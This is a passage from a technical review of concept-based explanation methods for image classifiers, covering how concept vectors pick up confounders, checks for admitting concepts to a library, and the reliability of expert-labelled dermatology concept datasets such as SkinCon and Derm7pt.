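The simplest check is to sort new pictures by the cosine similarity between their activations and the concept vector, then look at the top and bottom of the list. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector partly represents business clothing. When they sorted pictures of neckties by their "model women" vector, the top three showed women wearing neckties.

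Sorting pictures by a concept vector works best when the pictures don't show the concept. If every picture has a car, the top-ranked ones will have cars whatever the vector represents. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues sorted car pictures by a "car" vector and got wide street scenes with roads and buildings at the top, which suggests a confounder but is easy to mistake for success. They found sorting less useful for exposing confounders than the other visual checks they tried. They also warn that people who chose the concept are prone to see it in the results.

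Another check is to start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels so that the activations align more closely with the vector. Kim and colleagues did this for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies, and recognised each concept in the resulting patterns. The same technique can show what else a vector encodes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found water in the images produced from the "boat" vector, roads in those from "car", and grass or hay in those from "horse".

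Without random rotations, scaling and cropping during the optimisation, these images tend to be fine-grained noise that means nothing to a viewer. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also cite evidence that networks process such images differently from photographs. A road in the image is good reason to suspect that the vector represents something other than the intended concept, but this can also be true when the image shows nothing unrelated.

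### A "horse" classifier that never saw a horse

The main experiment in *Probing the Probes* shows how little accuracy guarantees. It used a ResNet50 network trained on ImageNet and objects from the Broden collection. For "horse", the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary linear classifier on pictures with and without horses.
2. Run it on further pictures without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels "horse".
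3. Train a second classifier with these false positives as its positive examples and the original negatives as its negatives.
4. Test both classifiers on the same held-out pictures, half of which do show horses.

The second classifier's examples contained no horses. Classifiers of this kind still averaged 74% accuracy over the 148 concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones, so on average they would pass CCE's threshold. The two vectors for a concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the similarity between any two different concepts (the closest pair, "countertop" and "toilet", had 0.54).

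The false positives themselves show what the classifiers had picked up. For "building" they had a lot of sky, and for "car" they had roads and buildings. A map of where the evidence came from gave a more surprising result for "building". A linear classifier's score is a sum over the activations, so it divides exactly among the locations in the picture. With weights v, activations z, intercept b and a grid of H × W locations,

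contribution of one location = b / HW + Σ (v × z over all activations at that location)

For many pictures, the "building" classifier used the upper corners. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that it was detecting sky there to distinguish outdoor pictures from indoor ones.

The 74% is solid evidence that accuracy can't establish alignment. The similarity of 0.62 is harder to interpret, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues probably overinterpret it as a sign that much of an ordinary classifier's accuracy comes from confounders. The procedure selects pictures because they lie on the positive side of the first classifier, so the second vector is bound to resemble the first somewhat. And a false positive need not involve a confounder. A good "horse" classifier might misclassify cows and donkeys as horses, and a second classifier trained on cows and donkeys would learn to detect four-legged bodies,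 which horses also have. Some of the false positives for "dog" seem to be of this kind, since they show other animals.

They also tried subtracting the shared part from the ordinary vector. For "car", this made roads and vegetation much less prominent in the optimised images. But if the false positives are cows, the subtraction also removes part of the horse. Using the false positives as extra negative examples seems safer, because the classifier can keep whatever helps to tell horses from cows.

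### Three measures of alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to use alongside accuracy.

**Hard accuracy** is accuracy on test pictures whose backgrounds have been replaced with random ones that don't contain the concept. A classifier that relies on pasture to detect horses should fail on a horse in front of a bookcase.

**The segmentation score** uses the map of contributions. It is the share of the positive evidence that falls inside the outline of the object.

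**Augmentation robustness** measures how little the score changes under alterations that preserve the concept, such as flipping the image horizontally, adding noise, converting it to greyscale or changing the background. It equals 1 minus the average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖, where Δz is the change in activations and v is the unit vector.

The results below include two other ways of computing a vector. One trains the vector so that its map of contributions matches the object's outline. The other restricts the vector to one weight per channel, a single kind of feature that the layer measures at every location, so that each feature has the same weight everywhere in the image.

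| How the vector was computed | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Difference of means | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Trained on outlines | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Classifier, one weight per channel | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Trained on outlines, one weight per channel | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

Guessing gives 0.5 in the first two columns, so the ordinary classifier loses most of its advantage over guessing when the background stops being informative. Part of the drop may come from the pasted backgrounds looking unnatural. The vectors trained on outlines lose much less accuracy, but they start lower, need outlined objects, and don't apply to blur or other qualities of the whole picture. They also favour surface texture. For "car", they responded to shiny metal, while the ordinary classifier responded to wheels and road.

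The segmentation score is difficult to judge without knowing the average size of the objects. If an object fills 16% of a picture, evidence spread evenly across the picture would give a score of 0.16.

Robustness is the weakest of the three. All the methods scored between 0.90 and 1, but a random vector would score about 0.997, because this layer has about 100,000 activations and a random direction in so large a space is almost perpendicular to any given change. The ordinary classifier scored between 0.94 and 0.99. A high score is therefore little evidence that the intended concept was learned, though a low score is still a warning.

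### What pattern-based vectors fix

Pahde and colleagues call the difference of means a pattern-based CAV and propose it to correct vectors that point the wrong way. It is meant to counter what they call distractor directions, meaning variation in the activations that is unrelated to the concept. Bright light was a distractor in the earlier example, where it tilted the classifier's vector but dropped out of the difference of means.

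Yet in the table above, the difference of means has the lowest hard accuracy. The two findings are compatible because subtracting the means cancels a distractor such as bright light, which varies in the same way in both sets, but leaves in a confounder such as roads, which are more common in pictures with cars. Pahde and colleagues mostly inserted the concept themselves, so little else differed between their positives and negatives, whereas Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used ordinary photographs, in which the background differs too.

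With ten examples, the two kinds of vector were almost identical. As the number of examples grew to 250, the classifiers became more accurate but the difference of means did not. This fits the earlier point that a single counterexample barely changes an average.

A pattern-based vector is therefore a good choice when the negatives are well matched or there are few examples. With unmatched photographs, it accurately estimates a direction that does not represent the intended concept.

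### Layers, related concepts and position

A concept vector computed from good example images can still mislead in ways that a single accuracy figure doesn't show. *Explaining Explainability* examines three of these ways with its synthetic dataset, Elements. Each image contains several simple objects, and the user sets each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. The user also defines the classes, so they know in advance which concepts an accurate network has to use.

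**Vectors for the same concept can give conflicting results in different layers, even when the concept classifiers are accurate.** In a network trained on Elements, classifiers for shapes were at least 93% accurate in every layer tested. But for the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score of "cross" indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy was above 96% in all the layers compared, but "striped" raised the scores for tiger and leopard in the penultimate layer and seemed irrelevant to them in earlier layers.

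There is a mathematical reason to expect some disagreement. Two vectors are equivalent only if adding the first in the early layer has the same effect on every picture as adding the second in the later layer. The paper proves that this is possible only if the computation between the layers is the sum of a linear function and a periodic function whose period equals the early vector. Real networks are very unlikely to meet that condition.

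To see how often the disagreement matters, the researchers computed a consistency score. If p is the share of layers in which a concept's TCAV score is above the score for random vectors,

consistency = |2p − 1|

The score is 1 if all layers agree and 0.5 if they split three to one. It averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, so layers usually agree. But it was 0.5 or less for 23% of the combinations on Elements and 14% on ImageNet. In those cases, a researcher who tested only one layer could easily have reported the opposite result.

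**Vectors can mix related concepts.** The researchers trained networks on versions of Elements that differed in how strongly red was associated with triangles. When all combinations were equally common, the vectors for red and triangle weren't similar. When triangles were the only red shape, they became slightly similar, and when red and triangles always occurred together, the vectors were nearly the same. Even the slight similarity distorted an explanation, giving red a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was irrelevant to the class and the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. The vectors for red, blue and green were also negatively related, so the red vector partly represented "not blue and not green".

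**Vectors can depend on position.** If the positive pictures have stripes only on the left, the vector represents stripes on the left. You can detect this by arranging the vector's weights by location and computing their length at each one. Similar lengths across locations suggest that position doesn't matter. Position-dependent vectors can also help test whether a network has learned position. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, "stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score and "stripes on the right" often had no significant effect, which showed that the network had learned the position.

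The paper recommends computing vectors in several layers, checking that related concepts are as similar as expected, and mapping each vector by position. It then applies this advice to a network that detects melanoma, using 70 pictures per concept from the Derm7pt collection. With random negatives, the classifiers for medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. With negatives in which the concept was labelled "absent", accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. The TCAV scores showed irregular features counting towards malignancy, as a dermatologist would expect, and were largely consistent across layers.

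However, with the "absent" negatives, the vectors for concepts with opposite meanings were often the most similar to each other. "Regular vascular structures", for example, resembled "irregular vascular structures" more than any other concept. The researchers concluded that neither set of medical vectors could support an explanation. A likely cause, described for streaks in the previous section, is that with "absent" negatives both vectors mainly represent the presence of vessels and not their regularity. The TCAV scores would not have revealed this problem, which is a good reason not to treat plausible results as a test of alignment.

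### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

An explanation such as "this is a bathroom because it has a toilet and a shower" suggests that the network first detects the toilet and the shower. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether that is plausible by comparing how well models recognise concepts and classes. They trained a linear classifier for each Broden concept on the features of a ResNet18 network and measured its average precision, adjusted for how rare the concept is. Average precision is high when the classifier ranks pictures that show the concept above those that don't.

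The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes that such concepts are supposed to explain. For bird species the gap was even wider, at 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. The researchers then took ten scene classes and the five most important concepts in the explanation of each. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to recognise than the class itself. For "bathroom", all five were:

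| Class or concept | Normalised average precision |
|---|---|
| **Bathroom (class)** | **43.3%** |
| Toilet | 39.9% |
| Shower | 18.8% |
| Countertop | 12.6% |
| Bathtub | 11.1% |
| Screen door | 9.6% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a concept must be easy to learn to be part of a correct explanation, and that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. On this view, the bathroom explanation can't be correct.

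That inference is too strong. A class can be easier to recognise than any of the cues it depends on, because a network can combine weak cues. Suppose a network has five detectors, each right 70% of the time, whose errors are independent. A majority vote among them is right 84% of the time, so the network would be using all five even though each is less reliable than the result. A toilet may also be half hidden or out of the frame, while the rest of the room is still enough to identify the class.

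The comparison is also slightly uneven. The class figures come from a network trained specifically to recognise scenes, while each concept got only a linear classifier on features learned for another purpose. Ramaswamy and colleagues tried features from a scene network and found no significant difference, which partly answers this objection. But a network trained end to end to detect toilets would presumably do better than a linear classifier on either set of features.

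The best argument for their position is that the vote works only if the detectors' errors are independent. If five detectors are each right 70% of the time and all fail on the same pictures, the majority is also right only 70% of the time. Detectors for concepts from the same kind of room probably do share errors. In the experiments of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, the vector for "toilet" had a cosine similarity of 0.54 with "countertop", 0.50 with "towel" and 0.44 with "sink". These vectors therefore seem to contain something like "bathroom", and using them to explain a prediction of "bathroom" would be close to circular.

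A concept that is hard to recognise needs more evidence but isn't disqualified. Its vector should also work on images outside the class. A "toilet" vector, for example, should respond to a toilet in a showroom but not to a bathroom with no toilet in view. If the vector fails this test, the explanation is wrong about toilets, even if the network does use toilets to make its prediction.

### When the library's pictures differ from the task

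A concept vector can also align with its concept on the library's images but fail on the images it is supposed to explain. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) measured this for concept bottleneck models that add only concept vectors and a small final classifier to a fixed, trained network.

Class accuracy is no evidence for any of the three claims, although researchers often judge such models by it. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random ones and found that class accuracy was nearly as good, provided there were enough of them. This is because the final classifier can recover the original activations from the scores. For example, if a layer has two activations, a and b, and two meaningless "concepts" have scores a + b and a − b, then half the sum of the scores is a and half their difference is b.

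They then used Elements, where the correct concepts are known. The task was to classify pictures of a single object into 36 classes, and the vectors came from four different kinds of picture:

| Source of the concept pictures | Concept accuracy on the same kind of picture | Concept accuracy on the task | Similarity to the true direction | Class accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
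| The task itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Abstract patterns | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

A final classifier trained on the scores reached a class accuracy of 1.00 in all four cases. The last column instead gives the accuracy of the rule that would be correct if each score measured the concept it is named after. Under this rule, accuracy fell to 21% with vectors from abstract patterns. Held-out accuracy on the library's own pictures was 98%, so it did not reveal the problem.

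The second row shows the opposite error. The direction is almost perfect, but the concept accuracy on the task is only 70%. This is probably because a picture full of striped objects contains more stripes than a picture of one, so the classifier sets its threshold too high for single objects. TCAV wouldn't be affected because it uses only the direction, but CCE also uses the threshold to decide whether a concept is already present.

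Researchers can anticipate these failures without concept labels for the task by training a classifier to tell the library's images from the task's images by their activations. If the classifier's error rate is e, the estimated distance between the two sets of images is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it never errs. On Elements, this distance had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the concept vectors' error on the new images. However, this evidence comes from only four kinds of synthetic image, and almost any two photograph collections differ detectably, so the distance is better for choosing between two sources than for rejecting a single source.

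The study also compared random mistakes in the labels with systematic ones. When the researchers flipped 25% of the correct labels at random, the resulting model still recognised the concepts in 98% of cases. When they used labels from the vision-language model CLIP instead, the figure was only 56%. Random mistakes largely cancel out, as random stray pictures do in a difference of means. But a labeller that reports a boat whenever it detects water makes the same mistake every time, so the vector comes to include water as part of the concept.

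The vectors trained on randomly flipped labels detected the concepts almost perfectly, but their average similarity to the true directions was only 0.02, a figure that Schmalwasser and colleagues don't discuss. They count these vectors as faithful because they define faithfulness by how well a model predicts the concepts. The vectors could still be useless for TCAV or CCE, which move activations along the vector.

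### Checks for admitting a concept

There is no standard test of alignment, and most of the measures above have no established pass mark. The checks below start with those that take the least work. The first examines the images themselves and is needed only once, while the others have to be repeated for each new network.

1. **Check the labels.** Someone who didn't collect the pictures sorts a shuffled mix of positives and negatives, given only the concept's name. If they often disagree with the labels, the name or the pictures need work.
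2. **Measure held-out accuracy in several layers.** With 100 positives and 100 negatives in the test set, the standard error is at most 3.5 points. If no layer does clearly better than guessing, the concept gets no vector for this network, but it can stay in the library for others.
3. **Inspect the false positives.** Run the classifier on several hundred pictures without the concept and look at the 50 with the highest scores. If they share a road or a stretch of sky, add pictures of that kind to the negatives and train again.
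4. **Test unusual combinations.** Collect pictures of the concept without its usual setting and of the setting without the concept, such as horses on beaches and empty pastures. Accuracy should hold up on both. This is the most direct test of alignment, and it avoids the artificial look of pasted backgrounds.
5. **Compare the vector with others.** It should stay similar when the random negatives are redrawn, and it shouldn't be closest to a concept with the opposite meaning. Map it by position if the concept can appear anywhere in a picture.
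6. **Try it on the task's own pictures.** Label a few dozen of the pictures that the network is meant to classify and check the concept's accuracy there.
7. **Measure use last.** Compute sensitivities in several layers, apply the significance test, and where possible alter the concept in real pictures to see whether the prediction follows. A result of "no effect" is a finding about the network and no reason to drop the concept.

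## Concepts defined by researchers and domain experts

A library with the wrong concepts may be of little use, even if each vector matches its name perfectly. Machine-learning researchers tend to choose concepts that are already labeled in a dataset. Domain experts, such as doctors, choose the terms they use at work, but someone then has to label the images.

### What researchers choose

For everyday photographs, researchers can reuse long lists of existing labels. Broden covers 1,197 concepts, and Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a collection of 11,788 bird photographs, has 312 attributes. Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) point out in *SkinCon* that there is no established vocabulary for describing everyday photographs, so the creators of each dataset decide what to label. Researchers who reuse the labels don't have to create their own, but they inherit those decisions.

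Everyday labels work less well on specialist images. When Abid and colleagues applied CCE to skin photographs, they kept their everyday concepts in the library, and the method sometimes gave "water" or "ashcan" as the reason for a model's mistake. They suspect the vectors for these concepts resembled skin textures for which the library had no concept, and they say users can easily discard such suggestions. But a wrong suggestion with a medical name would be much harder to notice.

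Researchers are good at thinking of technical faults. Of the eight concepts that Abid and colleagues added for skin, six are the image qualities described earlier, such as blur and zoom, and the other two are dark skin type and skin hair. None describes a disease. The 48 terms that dermatologists chose for SkinCon, a collection of labelled skin photographs, describe the skin in detail but leave out blur, lighting and distance. The labeller could only mark a poor picture as unusable, which removed 480 pictures. A library made only of these terms could not be used to attribute a mistake to a blurred photograph.

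### The retinopathy study

Kim and colleagues used doctors' concepts to examine a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors base them on signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues computed TCAV scores for these signs and discussed the results with one doctor.

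At level 4, the scores agreed with medical practice. They were high for the relevant signs and low for a sign that doctors don't use at that level. At level 1, a type of aneurysm labelled HMA had a fairly high score, although doctors associate it with level 2. The network often graded level 1 images as level 2, and the doctor said she would like the network to give HMA less weight at level 1.

Without her knowledge of the grades, the HMA score would have looked like a success, since HMA is a real sign of the disease. But the score does not fully explain the errors. It means that more HMA raises the network's score for level 1, which on its own would make the network grade true level 2 images as level 1. The reported error was the opposite. An explanation would also have to include the effect of HMA on the network's score for level 2. The study also used relative CAVs, so a high HMA score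 is high relative to the other signs.

### CCE's skin and X-ray concepts

Abid and colleagues tested CCE on a network that sorts skin photographs into 114 conditions and is right only 20% of the time. For the concept "dark skin type", the 25 positive images showed the two darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a common classification of skin colour, and the 25 negative images showed the two lightest.

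For one condition, allergic contact dermatitis, they report 259 training images of light skin, 137 of intermediate skin and 24 of dark skin. They then ran CCE on 24 test images of dark skin with this condition that the network had misclassified. In 23 of them, dark skin type was among the three concepts whose removal would help most. (It is odd that both figures are 24. With their random split of 80% for training and 20% for testing, 24 training images should leave about six for testing, so one figure may cover the whole dataset.)

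With 176 concepts to choose from, 23 out of 24 is not luck, but it doesn't show that skin colour caused the mistakes. Pictures of dark skin make up about 13% of the dataset, so a network with 20% accuracy must also misclassify at least three quarters of the other pictures. Abid and colleagues don't report a useful comparison, which would be to run CCE on images of dark skin that the network classified correctly, or on those of conditions with plenty of dark skin in the training data. If CCE recommended removing dark skin there too, the result would describe what the pictures have in common and not why the network misclassified them.

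Abid and colleagues' second medical test used a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its training images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and showed only frontal views, while the test images came from Stanford and included side (lateral) views. The network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.903 on NIH images and 0.779 on Stanford images. The added concepts were lateral view, frontal view, two related conditions, gender and age under 24, with 100 pairs of images each. In all 150 misclassified side views that they sampled, removing the concept "lateral view" would help most to correct the prediction.

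The 150 mistakes probably provide closer to one confirmation than 150. The usual version of this network has only a linear layer above the concept vectors, so a step of a given size along a concept vector changes the score by the same amount in every image. Removing "lateral view" therefore either raises the pneumothorax score in every image or lowers it in every image, so it can correct missed cases or false alarms but not both. The 150 mistakes were probably all of one kind, and most of their agreement follows from the linear layer. The researchers also knew in advance that the training data had no side views. They could have found the problem without any concepts by comparing the network's accuracy on frontal and side views.

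### What a clinician's confirmation adds

A cardiologist reviewed CCE's explanations, as did the dermatologist who found them plausible. Their approval is evidence about the pictures rather than the network, because blur, for example, makes a picture hard for people to read whether or not it affected the network.

Experts can also find a reason for almost any result. Daneshjou and colleagues used SkinCon to build a concept bottleneck model that predicts whether a skin lesion is malignant. The model counted ulcers and telangiectasia (small visible blood vessels) as evidence of cancer, which they say makes clinical sense because both are common in skin cancers. It counted scars as evidence against cancer, which also makes sense because many harmless conditions leave scars. But they also note that skin cancer can return next to a surgical scar, so the opposite result would have been just as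 easy to explain. Although its weights seemed sensible, the model had an AUC of only 0.639 on independent images (guessing gives 0.5).

A clinician's approval would be stronger evidence if the clinician had a real chance to reject the explanation. Researchers could mix CCE's explanations with decoys, such as explanations for other pictures, and check whether the clinician prefers the real ones without knowing which they are. They would still have to change the picture, for instance by sharpening it, to find out what the network responded to. The doctor in the retinopathy study went beyond approval by pointing out a disagreement between the network and medical practice, which researchers can compare with the network's errors.

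### Derm7pt and SkinCon

Derm7pt has 1,011 images of skin lesions, labelled for the seven criteria of a melanoma checklist. Doctors apply the checklist to what they see through a dermoscope, a magnifying instrument. *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection* gives the scoring rule:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 2 |
| Blue-white veil | 2 |
| Atypical blood vessels | 2 |
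| Irregular streaks | 1 |
| Irregular dots or globules | 1 |
| Irregular pigmentation | 1 |
| Regression structures | 1 |

A total score of three or more indicates melanoma. A lesion with a blue-white veil and irregular streaks scores three, but an observer who doesn't recognise the veil would give it only one.

These criteria suit a library for explaining melanoma classifiers, and several of the studies described earlier used Derm7pt for this, including the one with a shared negative set. The criteria help little with other skin diseases, and Daneshjou and colleagues note that Derm7pt lacks images of dark skin.

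SkinCon was created to cover skin disease more broadly. Two dermatologists, with five and six years of experience, chose its 48 terms from the standard clinical vocabulary with help from a widely used textbook. A single dermatologist with six years of experience then labelled 3,230 images from Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection taken from online atlases, and 656 from Diverse Dermatology Images, a set with a more even range of skin tones.

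Terms chosen by experts may have too few example images. In the larger part of SkinCon, erythema (redness) appears in 2,139 images, but abscess, burrow and gray appear in only five each. For concept vectors, Daneshjou and colleagues used only the 22 of 48 terms with at least 50 images in that part, because accuracy on held-out images had levelled off at about 50 examples.

Dermatological terms have precise definitions, but a photograph may not contain the information needed to apply them. For example, a macule is a flat lesion less than 1 cm across, and a patch is a larger one. If there is no ruler in the picture, the labeller has to guess the lesion's size, and the network also lacks this information.

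### How often experts agree

In one of two checks of their labels, Daneshjou and colleagues had a dermatologist review 323 images together with the existing labels. The dermatologist accepted 1,056 of the 1,082 labels (97.6%). Showing reviewers the existing labels encourages them to agree, and this check could find wrong labels but not missing ones. Missing labels matter for a concept library because an image that shows scale but lacks the label "scale" may end up among the negative examples for that concept.

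In the second check, two other dermatologists independently labelled 956 images, and their labels agreed with SkinCon's 94% of the time. The paper doesn't specify whether this figure counts a yes-or-no decision for each of the 48 terms on every image. If it does, someone who ticked nothing would also agree about 94% of the time, because an average image has only about three of the terms.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

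kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the Fitzpatrick images, the observed agreement was 92%. If the validators ticked about as many terms as the original labeller, and all terms are treated alike, the agreement expected by chance is about 88%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or roughly 0.3. This is only an estimate from published totals, but it suggests much weaker agreement than the 94% figure does.

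Daneshjou and colleagues give no agreement figures for Derm7pt, but other dermatologists have measured agreement on many of the same criteria. In *Dermoscopy of Melanomas on the Trunk and Extremities in Asians*, two observers reached kappas between 0.55 and 0.80, depending on the feature. *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas* compared dermatologists with a colleague who had more than 20 years of experience. For atypical pigment network, which is worth two points on the checklist, four of them had kappas between 0.41 and 0.60, one had a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40, and one had a kappa no higher than 0.20.

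The definitions allow such differences. *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* defines an atypical network partly by "increased variability" in the colour, thickness and spacing of its lines, without specifying how much is enough. Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, describe dermoscopy as subjective and heavily dependent on experience.

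Having one person label every image, as in SkinCon, hides disagreements between dermatologists without resolving them. If that person calls a pigment network atypical sooner than colleagues would, all the labels for that concept reflect the habit, and the concept vector represents one dermatologist's version of the concept. Having a second person label even a hundred of the images would show which concepts depend on the labeller.

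### Training with wrong labels

Labels can also be wrong for reasons other than disagreement. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, mention tired labellers and automatic cropping, which can cut a bird's tail out of a picture still labelled "has tail". They also cite a check of ImageNet's animal pictures that found 12% of the validation labels were wrong.

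Concept Preference Optimization (CPO) changes how a concept bottleneck model learns. Ordinary training treats each concept label as correct and always pushes the model towards it. CPO assumes only that the label is better than the model's own prediction. At each step, it samples a prediction from the model's current probabilities and moves the model towards the label only if the two differ.

If p is the probability that the model currently gives to the label, the average push is proportional to 1 − p in ordinary training and to (1 − p)² in CPO. At p = 0.9, these factors are 0.1 and 0.01, so CPO pushes a nearly accepted label toward certainty much less. At p = 0.1, they are 0.9 and 0.81, so a wrong label that the model strongly contradicts still has almost its full effect in CPO.

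Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort CPO's training steps less than ordinary ones. But CPO makes all the steps smaller, including the useful ones, and halving every step of ordinary training would satisfy the same inequality. The experiments are better evidence. In one, they used the confidence ratings that CUB's labellers had given, and flipped 10% of the labels with the highest rating, 20% of those with the next, and so on up to 40%:

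| Training method | Species accuracy, original labels | Species accuracy, flipped labels | Concept AUC, original labels | Concept AUC, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.753 | 0.733 | 0.937 | 0.876 |
| CPO | 0.800 | 0.793 | 0.952 | 0.913 |

CPO did better than ordinary training in every column, but its concept scores also fell. With ordinary training, species accuracy fell by only 0.02 while concept AUC fell by 0.06, so tracking only species accuracy would have missed most of the decline. On celebrity faces with the original labels, however, CPO did worse than ordinary training, with a concept AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.873.

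Randomly flipping labels doesn't imitate an expert's consistent labelling habits, even if the flips are more frequent where the labeller was unsure. CPO also requires training the network, so it can't repair a concept vector computed from a frozen network. For a library, it is simpler to record each labeller's confidence and keep disputed images in a test set separate from the positive and negative examples.

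### Whether experts should choose the concepts

Abid and colleagues recommend building a library with expert guidance. Experts know which distinctions matter, as the HMA example shows, and they can act on an explanation that uses their own terms. For example, a dermatologist who reads "more ulceration" knows what to look for in the next picture.

The objection to expert-defined concepts is that a network may use features experts have no word for. Kim and colleagues hope that concept methods will one day help people learn from networks that outperform them, and such a network might well rely on something that a library of textbook terms can't reveal. CCE would still return the closest concepts in its library, as it did with "ashcan", and if these were clinical terms, the explanation would look convincing.

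This is a good argument against treating an expert list as complete, but not against using one. To test completeness, researchers could check how well the expert concepts predict the network's own outputs, including its mistakes. The SkinCon bottleneck model does not test this, because its final classifier learned to predict the diagnosis rather than the outputs of the network it was built on, which it outperformed with an AUC of 0.639 against 0.595. If expert terms leave much of a network's behaviour unexplained, researchers could next try technical properties they think of themselves, then unnamed concepts found by automatic methods.

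### Letting users accept and reject images

Some concepts depend on one person's judgment, so neither a dataset nor a profession can define them. *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google system for such concepts, for example "gourmet tuna", on which a sushi chef and a student may disagree. The user starts with a few phrases for what the concept includes, such as "seared tuna", and what it excludes, such as "canned tuna". The system retrieves matching pictures, the user accepts or rejects 100 of them, and the system trains a small classifier on the answers. In each of five further rounds, the user rates the 100 pictures the classifier is least certain about.

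Fourteen volunteers each built one concept. The whole process took about 24 minutes for 600 ratings, and after about five minutes the classifiers outperformed one that used only the concept's name. Crowd workers also rated images, following instructions written by the users that included notes on difficult cases. On the seven hardest concepts, classifiers trained on 600 ratings from the user beat those trained on 3,000 ratings from the crowd. Because the user had also labelled the test pictures, this result means that the written instructions failed to convey what the user had in mind, not that the crowd's ratings were wrong.

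The rated pictures could go straight into a concept library, and many of the rejected ones would be useful close negatives. However, the system selects borderline cases, so neither the accepted nor the rejected pictures are typical of their group. This could distort a difference of means, but adding some clear examples would help.

Users may also change their definitions as they work. For *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five content moderation experts and found that they refine a definition by searching for borderline images. Their system does this search for the user. For "healthy food", it might show salads with creamy dressing. One user commented that a light drizzle is acceptable but a lot of cream isn't. The system then rewrites the definition, which a vision-language model uses to classify images.

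Nine people without moderation experience each spent one session with this system and one searching for borderline images by hand, on different concepts. "Paid to play" refers to images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. The F1 score is high only if a classifier finds most of the right pictures and few wrong ones:

| Concept and method | F1 from the short description | F1 from the final definition |
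|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Each row covers only four or five people, so the comparison between the methods is weak, especially for healthy food, where the group working by hand started with a much higher score and had less room to improve. The final scores are more useful to someone building a library. After about 45 minutes of work on a definition, the classifier based on it still often disagreed with the person who wrote it. A library should therefore keep the labelled pictures as well as the definition, and users should recheck their first labels once the definition stops changing, because they may have had a different concept in mind when they started.

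## Concepts found or proposed automatically

Even careful experts overlook some concepts. Automatic methods try to fill this gap by discovering or proposing concepts. In discovery, an algorithm finds groups or directions in a network's activations, and a person or another model names them afterwards. The name can be wrong even when the pattern is real. In proposal, a language model or knowledge graph supplies the names, and another model supplies the image labels or the vectors. The main risk here is that a sensible name can be paired with a vector that doesn't represent it.

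### ACE

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which discovers concepts for one class at a time:

1. **Cut up the images.** Take 50 images of the class and divide each into regions of similar neighbouring pixels. Do this at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image, to capture objects, parts and textures. This gives about 7,250 segments.
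2. **Compute activations.** Stretch each segment to the network's input size, ignoring its proportions, and run it through the network up to a late layer.
3. **Cluster the segments.** Group segments whose activations lie close together. The algorithm, k-means, assigns each segment to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats.
4. **Drop outliers.** Remove segments that lie far from the centre of their cluster.
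5. **Score the clusters.** Treat each cluster as a concept and compute its TCAV score for the class.

Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, so ACE groups its segments into a cluster. ACE discards segments that appear in only one picture, such as a patch of grass. Discarding them keeps the clusters consistent, but it can also remove the cause of a rare mistake. The number of clusters is a setting. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that uses ACE, defaults to ten per class and lets the user change it.

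ACE can find concepts that a person might not have tested. In a network trained on ImageNet, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 training pictures of basketballs and found a jersey in 48 of them.

They also tested whether the important concepts were enough for a prediction. For each of 100 classes, they pasted segments from the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. In 20 classes, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The clusters therefore contain much of what the network uses, even without the object's overall shape.

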